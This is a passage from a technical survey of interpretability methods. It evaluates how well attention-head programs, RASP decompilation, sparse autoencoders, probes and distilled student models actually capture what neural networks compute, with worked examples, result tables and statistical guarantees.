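The parser finds which words depend on which. In "She reads old books", "books" depends on "reads", and "old" depends on "books", so the program divides the attention of "books" equally between "reads" and "old". This is a precise claim about a head, and anyone can test it on new sentences. The program assigns attention to later words, so it suits BERT but not GPT-2 or Llama. The website's version assumes every word is a single token. For the later programs, Hayes and colleagues supplied helper functions that match tokens to words.

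### How closely the programs match

To compare a head's matrix A with a program's matrix B, Hayes and colleagues use intersection-over-union (IoU):

IoU = (sum of the smaller of Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ) / (sum of the larger of Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ).

If a program always attends to the first token, each row of B is (1, 0, 0). When B is compared with the attention matrix of the head in the table above, the smaller entries add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5 and the larger ones to 1 + 1.1 + 1.4 = 3.5, so the IoU is 71%. The program gets this score even though it misses the link between "sat" and its subject.

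Each row of both matrices adds up to 1, so if a share s of the attention goes to the same places in both, then IoU = s/(2 − s). An IoU of 70% therefore means that about 82% of the attention matches.

Hayes and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 programs reach a median IoU of up to 70%. (The full library has one program for each of the 1,664 heads, but no model has more than 704.) Their averages for each model are:

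| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 704 | 672 |
| Mean IoU of the best program, main text | 69% | 74% | 79% |
| Mean IoU of the best program, appendix | 61% | 67% | – |
| Mean IoU of the program written for the head | 46% | 28% | – |
| Heads whose best program was written for another head | 95.8% | 99.9% | – |

The averages in the main text and the appendix differ by seven or eight points. Hayes and colleagues conclude from the main text's averages that larger models are easier to match, but in the appendix they describe Llama-3B's scores as moderate and GPT-2's as higher, so it is unclear whether size helps. BERT was the hardest to match.

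The last two rows show that most of the success comes from searching the library. The program that the language model wrote from a TinyLlama head's own attention patterns was usually a poor match for that head. For about 703 of the 704 heads, a program written for another head did better. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. It also means that many of the successful programs are simple, as they acknowledge.

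### Putting the programs into the model

Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of heads, starting with the best matches. Each program replaces only its head's matrix A. The values, MLP blocks and remaining heads still come from the network, so the result is a hybrid and not a readable model.

Replacing 25% of the heads raised average perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16%. On six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, Hayes and colleagues found no significant loss with up to 30–40% of the heads replaced. But each test had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a loss of a few points on one test would be hard to detect.

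The first of two controls showed that the choice of program matters a great deal. It gave each replaced head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program in place of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. With 25% replaced, TinyLlama scored 25.5% on SciQ, a science test where guessing gives 25%, and GPT-2 scored 38.5%.

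The second control deleted the heads by setting their outputs to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion and replacement gave almost the same scores until about half the heads were affected in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues write that their method can almost completely capture the function of up to 30–40% of heads. The test scores for these two models don't support that claim, because deleting most of those heads worked about as well as replacing them.

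### Heads that are easy to replace

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available to take the unneeded weight. This has little effect on the head's output if the first token's value vector is close to zero.

In "The cat sat", suppose the value of "The" is zero. The head's output for "sat" is then 0.3 times the value of "cat" plus 0.1 times the value of "sat". The program that always attends to "The" outputs zero. It matches 71% of the attention pattern by IoU but has the same effect as deleting the head. A program that attends to other tokens would add information that later layers don't normally receive, which is probably why the wrong programs did so much damage.

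Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that attend most to the first token. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Multiple-choice scores can stay fairly high even when a model becomes much worse at predicting text, which is another reason not to rely on them to judge the programs.

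A head that attends to the first token can still be useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similar first-token attention can have opposite effects on performance. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) looks beyond attention weights to measures such as the length of the first token's value vector.

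An even simpler replacement is a fixed attention pattern that ignores the words. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, chose the heads whose attention varied least between texts and fixed each one at its average pattern, which depends only on token positions. In a model about the size of GPT-2, fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 8.2% when done after training, but by about 0.8% when done halfway through, which let the rest of the model adapt. The 8.2% is only loosely comparable to the 16% of Hayes and colleagues, who used different models and texts and chose heads differently. But a head can evidently be easy to replace because its attention hardly depends on the text, and a program that analyses the sentence then adds little.

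Such heads can still be useful. When Li and colleagues continued training after the change, fixing half the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting the same heads raised it by 3.0%. They also trained models to recall eight pairs of items, then tested them on 64. The model with fixed heads got 54.4% right, compared with 26–29% for an ordinary model and two models with deleted heads.

Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention patterns, but only by IoU. A stronger test would replace the same heads' patterns in the model with two simple baselines, attention to the first token only and each head's average pattern, and compare perplexity. If the programs kept perplexity lower than both, the difference would measure what they capture about the text. The current evidence is strongest for the heads replaced later, where programs clearly do better than deletion.

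### Whole transformers as RASP programs

Even a perfect program for the matrix A would leave the values and the MLP blocks unexplained. Boix-Adserà cites a warning against interpreting attention patterns without considering how they interact with those blocks. RASP can describe all of these parts. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced it in 2021. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once with three main operations:

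- **select** determines how strongly each position attends to each other position
- **aggregate** uses these weights to combine information from several positions
- **element-wise operations** transform the information at each position separately, as an MLP block does.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into a version of RASP that uses the same attention formula as the network. They first rewrite the network exactly, as a program that starts with two variables, the token and the position, and creates a new variable for every route information can take through the heads. One variable might hold the tokens that the first head gathered. It has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so its entries have clear meanings without probes or sparse autoencoders.

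The rewriting works only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position. The programs also grow quickly, because the number of routes increases exponentially with the number of layers. A network with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, while one with four layers of four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Next, Huang and colleagues remove every line they can without changing the predictions much. They also try to replace the remaining weights with simple rules such as "key equals query". They count the translation as successful if some program matches the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of test inputs, and they keep the shortest such program.

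Both networks just mentioned had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and both programs shrank to the same three steps:

```text
share  = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
scores = project(share)
answer = softmax(scores)
```

The first step computes the share of each symbol in the string. For "b a b", that is 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. The second step uses these shares as scores, so b has the highest score.

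Another network had learned to copy a list without repeated items. Leaving out special tokens, its program has two main steps:

```text
before = aggregate(select(key position = own position - 1), token)
next   = aggregate(select(key's before = own token), token)
```

Suppose the network is copying 14 23 6 9 and has just written 23. The first step has labelled every position with the token before it, so the 6 is labelled 23. The second step finds that label and copies the 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, and the method recovered it automatically.

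A third program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Attention computes averages, so the program can't count brackets directly. Instead, it uses the share of the marker at the start of the text as a unit, since the marker occurs exactly once. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share.

### Which tasks succeed

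Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that worked best on the longer inputs.

| | Networks that still worked on longer inputs | Translated | Networks that did not | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks were finding the most frequent symbol, two versions of finding the more frequent bit, sorting, counting from one number to another, copying with no repeated items, copying with no repeated pairs, and copying in reverse. The failures were copying with repetitions, parity, and binary addition. The copying network got none of the longest inputs right. The parity network was right on 93.9% of inputs of the training length but only 63.2% of the longest ones, where guessing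 would give about 50%. The addition network was right on only 50% of inputs of the training length, so it had no correct algorithm to extract. Recurrent networks did learn addition, and MIPS turned one of them into Python.

These results support the idea that a transformer works on longer inputs when it has learned a short program. But a network may contain such a program even if the method fails to translate it. The method translated the networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not the one for depth three, although that network was right on every test. The translation failed because the linear replacement for layer normalisation changed the network's predictions too much.

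Success also depends on the random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with the same design for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. For finding the most frequent symbol, the method produced the same program from all ten networks. For copying without repeated items, it succeeded on seven networks and found three different programs. For counting, it succeeded on only one.

A program that begins as an exact rewriting of the network and covers everything between input and output gives better evidence about the network's own steps than matching attention patterns does. However, the program's output may differ from the network's on up to 10% of inputs. Some element-wise operations also have no simple rule, so a person has to work out their meaning from examples of inputs and outputs.

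The transformer in *Weights to Code* avoids many of these difficulties by design. Each head has to copy a single number from one position, so its rule is easy to identify. It usually goes back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent number. The extracted Python programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't do. But the design affects which program is extracted. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally uses an MLP module to compute one number plus any amount by which the other exceeds it. When the researchers removed the MLP modules, a head learned to copy the larger number instead.

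Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to be able to express a whole language model, because the model's training data are so varied. They consider it plausible that language models contain separate small programs for particular tasks, such as the induction heads already found in them. Looking for more would require extending the method, which so far applies only to networks that represent positions the way GPT-2 does. Most current language models represent positions differently.

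## How candidate features are searched for, and whether the network uses them

A student can only contain features that the search phase has found. A network's activations define far too many functions to test them all, so every search starts from assumptions about what the features look like. The earlier cases used five kinds of search:

| Search | What it assumes | What it costs | What it misses |
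|---|---|---|---|
| Growing clauses and testing each with a linear probe | The input consists of meaningful bits, and the network represents every step of the tree linearly | One probe per clause, or about 539,000 for a tree of depth 5 over 100 bits | Features that aren't clauses, and everything that extends a clause that fails its probe |
| Learning a dictionary of activations | Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at once | About 12 hours on one A100 graphics chip for one layer of a 2-billion-parameter language model, plus the cost of naming the entries | Rare features, and features that need several directions |
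| Turning hidden states into discrete codes | The states form tight clusters or a regular grid | Little for whole numbers, but four bits already allow 2 × 10¹³ ways to label the clusters | Continuous quantities, and codes blurred by noise |
| Searching over expressions | The inputs have meanings, and a short formula with the listed operations exists | Grows exponentially with the number of inputs | Long formulas, and formulas that need an operation not on the list |
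| Asking a language model for proposals and checking them on held-out data | A few examples reveal the pattern, and words or code can describe it | About 9 cents per attention head | Patterns with no familiar description, and patterns that the chosen examples don't show |

The clause search provably finds every feature the student needs, but only under very strict assumptions. The other searches can miss a feature without any sign of a problem. For example, checking a language model's proposals on held-out data removes wrong candidates but can't add missing ones.

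Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, which makes it hard to measure what a dictionary misses. To get around this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. The most common directions appeared in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were common.

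The number of directions found also depended on the type of dictionary, even when all the directions were equally common. The most successful type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for each example, found 99.9% of them. Another type found three out of 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variation. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when almost all its directions are wrong.

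### Reading a feature and changing it

A probe can read a feature correctly even if the network doesn't use that feature to produce its answers. In a comparison from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, probes were 94% accurate on a trained language model and 84% accurate on the same model with random weights. The random model had learned nothing, but probes could still succeed because its activations depended on its input.

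Testing whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and running the rest of the network. Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Patching replaces the feature's value with its value on another input.

Suppose a network decides whether to approve loans, and its last layer has two neurons. The first, n₁, is 1 if the applicant has a high income, and the second, n₂, is 1 if the applicant lives in a city. The network approves the loan if n₁ is at least 0.5. A probe with weights (0, 1) predicts city residence perfectly, although the decision doesn't depend on it. Patching shows this, because replacing a rural applicant's n₂ with a city applicant's doesn't change the decision.

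Steering can give the wrong answer in this example. A common way to find a feature's direction is to subtract the average activations of inputs without the feature from the average activations of inputs with it. If 80% of city applicants and 20% of rural applicants have high incomes, the direction for city residence is (0.6, 1). Adding it to a rural applicant with a low income changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.6, 1), and the network approves the loan. City residence seems to have caused the approval, but adding the direction also raised the income activation by 0.6.

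Ablation can fail in the opposite way, by missing a feature the network uses. If the network stored income twice and approved the loan when either copy was 1, deleting one copy would not change its decisions. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, also point out that deleting a concept can create activations that no real input produces, and that the network's response to those may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

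Features that detect a concept equally well can differ in how well they steer a model's output towards it. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factorised the activations inside a language model's MLP blocks into groups of neurons that activate together. They amplified one feature at a time while the model continued the words "I think that", and another language model rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the feature's concept. The features detected concepts about as well as published sparse autoencoders did, but steered the text better than both those autoencoders and directions found by subtracting average activations. However, amplifying a feature far beyond its usual range may produce effects that the feature doesn't have on ordinary text.

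Some studies only compare directions, without interventions, for example by checking whether a dictionary entry points the same way as a human concept. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, object that ordinary similarity gives equal weight to dimensions that don't affect the output. They weight each direction by how much a small step along it changes the prediction, which in the loan example would leave only n₁. They tested this on simulated positions on a round Earth. A traveller who gets closer to one pole expects to get further from the other, but going deeper underground shortens both distances. The weighted measure detected that a concept (depth) was missing from the list of known concepts, while ordinary similarity did not.

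### Evidence for and against linear features

Two of the five searches, clause growing and dictionary learning, rely on features being linear. Boix-Adserà cites more than 20 empirical papers in support of the linear representation hypothesis. Much of the evidence consists of successful probes, which are weak support on their own because probes also work fairly well on random networks. Successful steering is stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response. Boix-Adserà also recovered decision trees from trained networks, and there are proofs that training makes certain simple functions linear. Together, these results make it likely that many important features are approximately linear. But researchers mostly test features they already have in mind, so there is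 little evidence about the rest.

Shafran and colleagues list four papers that challenge the hypothesis. In one, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose each day is a point on a circle in a plane, a seventh of a turn after the day before. A probe pointing towards Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days, so a cut-off of 0.8 detects Wednesday. But no linear function equals 1 on Wednesday and 0 on every other day. The best linear fit explains only a third of the variation, so a search that requires an exact fit would reject the feature. A sparse autoencoder might represent the circle with seven separate entries. That would lose the order of the days, so a student model that had to compute "three days later" would need a lookup table instead of a single rotation.

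Csordás and colleagues found another kind of exception in recurrent networks, which can store a sequence by giving each position a different scale. As a simple version, suppose one neuron stores three random bits as

h = x₁ + x₂/10 + x₃/100.

The value 1.01 then means that the bits are 1, 0 and 1. All three can be recovered from h, but the best linear probe for x₂ explains only about 1% of its variation, because x₁ has a much larger effect on h. A sparse autoencoder would not solve this, because h has only one direction. Turning the states into discrete codes would succeed, because h takes only eight values. A failed linear search is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

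### Do different seeds give the same dictionary?

If a sparse autoencoder found the network's true features, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets these weights. They matched the entries of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For a small language model, 42% of the roughly 33,000 dictionary entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 were. Even across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses features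 that people could understand.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and also compared several other types. They call an entry stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| Type of sparse autoencoder | Entries active at once | Variation explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
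|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

On average, a TopK entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller (16,384 entries) and the comparison used only decoder directions. Features that recur across seeds may still be wrong. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK in these runs, but in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data it found fewer than a tenth of the true directions, while TopK found 43%.

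Unstable entries matter less than stable ones. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable entries, and often respond to fragments of words. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than deleting a quarter as many stable entries did.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries from different runs span nearly the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ, so they aren't just noise. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed determines which set the autoencoder finds. Features arranged in a circle could cause the same ambiguity. Paulo and Belrose likewise suggest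 that different seeds may lead to different linear approximations of a nonlinear feature.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable entries, but only to about 8%. A better remedy is to pool the entries from several runs and keep the ones that recur. After brief further training, dictionaries built this way were more stable than ordinary ones and rebuilt the activations about as well. But discarding the rare, unstable entries could be a mistake if the student has to reproduce rare exceptions.

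### Random networks and random dictionaries

A random network provides another check, since it has no learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used a language model to describe what activates each dictionary entry, then scored the description by how well it predicted the entry's activations. In many cases, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained models were similar. When they replaced the input with random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

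However, most entries in random models responded to one token or a few, while entries in the later layers of trained models depended less on particular tokens. In *SAEBench*, autoencoders on the trained model also did better on most tests, and when Gerasimov and colleagues used a random GPT-2, the share of stable entries fell sharply. A good description is therefore weak evidence of a learned feature, but the evidence is stronger if the entry also recurs across seeds.

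Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 when used to detect concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 when used to edit specific facts.

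This shows that these scores can't confirm that a dictionary's directions are correct, but not that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. A vector made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a perpendicular target direction satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the target, whereas a random direction in a layer of this size (2,304 dimensions) would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each entry is active, was also free to learn in this version.

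### Clear names, weak effects

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have the same problem. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 entries on the image encoder of such a model. They scored each entry's interpretability by how well its activations matched the closest of 1,197 visual concepts. To measure steerability, they showed the model a blank white image, activated the entry, and checked whether the model's one-word description matched that concept.

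| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low interpretability** | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| **High interpretability** | 19.9% | 18.8% |

About 81% of entries therefore scored low on at least one measure. But "high" only means above the average for this dictionary, so the table doesn't show what share of entries is useful in absolute terms. It is more informative about how interpretability and steerability are related. If they were independent, about 17% of entries would score high on both, which is close to the actual 18.8%. So knowing that an entry has a clear name is almost no help in predicting whether activating it will produce that concept.

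The dictionary also had no entry for 27–45% of the concepts on two lists related to ImageNet, the set of photographs it was trained on. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore delete the weakest entries and add new ones trained on concepts the user chooses.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders by distinguishing between known and unknown concepts. They argue that most of the negative results come from tasks where someone names a concept in advance and uses the autoencoder to detect or steer it. In one study with 113 such detection tasks, classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers using the original activations. This is expected, because the autoencoder computes its features from those activations and can't add information to them. But a classifier trained to detect a named concept can't reveal one that nobody has thought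 of. Sparse autoencoders have, for example, helped researchers discover which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it.

This is a good argument for using dictionaries in the search phase, where extra candidates do little harm. It is a weaker argument for relying on them in the finished student, which needs every feature that matters to the network's answers, whereas a researcher looking for surprising patterns can succeed with a few good entries.

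### Surrogate Faithfulness

Many methods explain an image classifier's answer with a list of concepts, how strongly each is present, and how important each is to each class. Kumar and Ahuja's test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), checks whether these numbers lead to the classifier's output:

estimated score for a class = sum over its concepts of (importance × strength).

SURF turns the scores into probabilities and measures how much of the total probability the explanation puts on different classes than the classifier does. If the classifier gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog" but the explanation gives 90% and 10%, the error is 0.2.

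Earlier tests were less strict than SURF. One of them rebuilt the activations from the concepts and passed them to the original classifier, without using the importances that the user sees. Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests on an exact explanation, made from the classifier's own final weights, and SURF gave it an error of 0. With random importances, SURF's error rose to 0.862, but the earlier test still gave a perfect score. When the concepts were random too, SURF's error was 0.883.

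They then compared seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class:

| Method | SURF error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The sparse autoencoder did best, but it still put nearly a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. HU-MCD and MCD, which describe each concept with several directions instead of one, came next. The last three methods did about as badly as random explanations or worse. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

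Part of the error may come from the scale of the scores rather than the choice of concepts. Halving every class score leaves the top class unchanged but brings the probabilities closer together. This would explain how ICE can agree on the top class 98.9% of the time and still have an error of 0.628. Despite its name, SURF also measures fidelity rather than faithfulness, because it compares only outputs. The test covers only the final layer, where class scores are a weighted sum of the activations.

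### Simplified models on new data

A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second layer's attention head finds the most recent unmatched bracket by comparing nesting depths. They used 1,000 training strings to simplify this head's queries and keys in two ways. One kept only the few directions with the most variation, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster.

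With only four directions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The directions with the most variation seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for familiar strings, but new ones require finer distinctions.

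A third simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. It matched the original on new patterns but not on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplification did slightly better. As with the dark-matter formula, a student that generalises better than the original is still a poor predictor of the original's behaviour.

The same problem appeared in larger transformers trained on Java code. Friedman and colleagues found the biggest effect when they simplified one attention head, apparently an induction head. The simplified model's predictions of repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in real code help predict brackets. They simplified only one part of a model at a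 time, and simplifying a whole model could cause larger differences.

### Repeating the distillation

Different sampled inputs can produce different students from the same source. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) distilled one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) 100 times, using 1,000 new artificial inputs each time. Their method also works with any other black box. They counted two student trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if the exact cut-offs differed. The table shows how often the most common student appeared before and after they applied their method for choosing the number of inputs.

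| Student | Mammography, before | Mammography, after | Breast cancer, before | Breast cancer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth 3 | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| List of up to three if-then rules | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

Two people who each distilled the breast-cancer model once, with 1,000 inputs, would have had at most an 11% chance of getting the same tree. The most common student in the first round did not always win in the end. The list of rules that won 94% of the time on the mammography data had appeared in only 19% of the earlier runs.

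The method estimates how many inputs it takes to tell two candidate students apart. Let g be the gap between their average errors against the source, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between their errors on a single input. A repeat of the experiment will favour the same student with probability at least 1 − α if

number of inputs ≥ 2·z²·σ²/g²,

where z is about 1.645 for α = 0.05. The factor 2 is there because both the original run and the repeat have sampling error. If σ = 0.2, a gap of 0.01 requires about 2,200 inputs, and a gap of 0.001 about 216,000. Zhou and colleagues stop at 100,000, so nearly tied students can still change places. An earlier method, which Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) describe in *Approximation Trees*, applies a similar test to each question as the tree grows.

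Distillation can produce the same student every time even when another student describes the source nearly as well. If one tree is slightly more accurate than another, a large enough sample will consistently favour it. Zhou and colleagues also keep the input features fixed. If the features come from a sparse autoencoder, a different seed can change them, and drawing more inputs for the assembly phase won't remove that variation.

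## Guarantees on average over inputs, outside Boolean functions

A distillation method that returns the same student every time can still return a poor one. Two kinds of guarantee address this. The first certifies an existing student by bounding how often it disagrees with the source network on inputs from a distribution D, which is easy for any type of input. The second is a theorem showing in advance that a method will find a good student. This is much harder to obtain, and the theorem for decision trees applies only to inputs that are strings of bits.

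### Certifying a student

One can certify a student by drawing n fresh inputs at random from D, running both models on them and counting the disagreements. The inputs can be photographs, sentences or blood tests, because the calculation uses only the count. If the student disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n draws is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So 3,000 draws without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the student disagrees with the network on at most 0.1% of inputs from D. Angluin's random tests for automata use the same calculation.

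When some disagreements do turn up, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ observed share of disagreements + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so if there are 200 disagreements (2%), the error is guaranteed to be at most 3.2%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a true error near 50%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution lowers the bound to about 2.25%.

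The draws must be fresh, meaning that they were not used to choose the student. A student that memorised the network's answers to 3,000 inputs and answers 0 to everything else would pass a test on those inputs. If the draws are used to pick the best of K finished students, ln(K/δ) must replace ln(1/δ) in the formula. With 1,000 candidates, the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points.

For students that output numbers, such as formulas, a similar bound holds for the squared error if it can never exceed some value M:

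mean squared error ≤ observed mean squared error + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This can be a weak guarantee. If all outputs lie between 0 and 10, the squared error is at most M = 100, and 10,000 draws give a margin of 1.22. The bound then allows a root-mean-square error of 1.1 even for a student that matched the network on every draw. Without a limit M, there is no guarantee. A student that is wrong by a million on one input in a million has a mean squared error of a million, and 10,000 draws would miss the bad input 99% of the time.

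It is often more useful to choose a tolerance and count the predictions that miss by more than that. Each prediction then either passes or fails, as with Boolean functions, so the outputs don't need to be bounded. If none of 3,000 predictions is off by more than 0.1, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of inputs have a larger error.

### When the target class contains an exact copy

Finding the student is harder, even with unlimited computing time. The method can query the network on any input, but D is unknown, so the method needs samples from D to learn which inputs matter.

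Boix-Adserà shows that distillation needs very few samples if perfect distillation is possible. Perfect distillation is possible when, for every source network in the class under study and every ε and δ above zero, some algorithm can reach that accuracy with students from one fixed target class. If the number of possible inputs is a finite number N, no samples are necessary. Perfect distillation must be able to achieve an error below 1/N when D gives all N inputs equal weight, which rules out even one disagreement. The target class must therefore contain an exact copy of the network, and the algorithm can return it.

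If the inputs can be listed one after another without end, as all strings can, then

n = ln(1/δ)/ε, rounded up,

samples are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300, however complicated the source and target classes are. Distilling a network that reads bit strings into a finite automaton shows why. Draw 300 strings and note the length of the longest, say 40 bits. Then return an automaton that agrees with the network on every string of up to 40 bits. One always exists, since an automaton can have a separate state for each string. It can be wrong only on longer strings. If more than 1% of the strings in D were longer, the chance that all 300 draws had at most 40 bits would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

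The example also shows that the theorem guarantees little in practice. There are about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 bits, and an automaton with a state for each would be as unreadable as the network. The theorem limits the number of samples but not the computing time or the size of the student. Boix-Adserà also points out that it doesn't apply if the target class must grow as ε shrinks, for instance if greater accuracy requires larger circuits. It also doesn't help with a small fixed class, such as trees with fifteen questions, unless the class contains an exact copy of the network.

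### When the best student is only an approximation

Agnostic distillation, which asks for a student nearly as good as the best in the target class, can require far more samples. Boix-Adserà proves this with a network that always outputs 0. The inputs come in m pairs, and each student outputs 1 on one member of every pair and 0 on the other. Every student is therefore wrong on half of all possible inputs, and the best one is wrong on the rarer member of each pair. The network's weights contain no information about which member is rarer, so the algorithm has to find out from samples, pair by pair. This takes at least m/(20,000·ε²) samples for ε up to 0.01. At ε = 0.01 that is m/2, or about 3 × 10²⁹ for inputs of 100 bits. (The theorem allows failure probabilities up to 1/2, but the printed proof covers only those below 1/70.)

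With infinitely many pairs, no finite number of samples is enough, because D might be spread over any number of pairs. *Learning a Classifier When the Labeling Is Known* (Ben-David and Ben-David, 2011) had already studied this problem for arbitrary labelling functions, and Boix-Adserà credits it with the first proof that the problem can be impossible to solve. For classes that can be learned from labelled examples, Ben-David and Ben-David found that the number of samples needed to reach error ε is either zero, proportional to 1/ε, or at least proportional to 1/ε².

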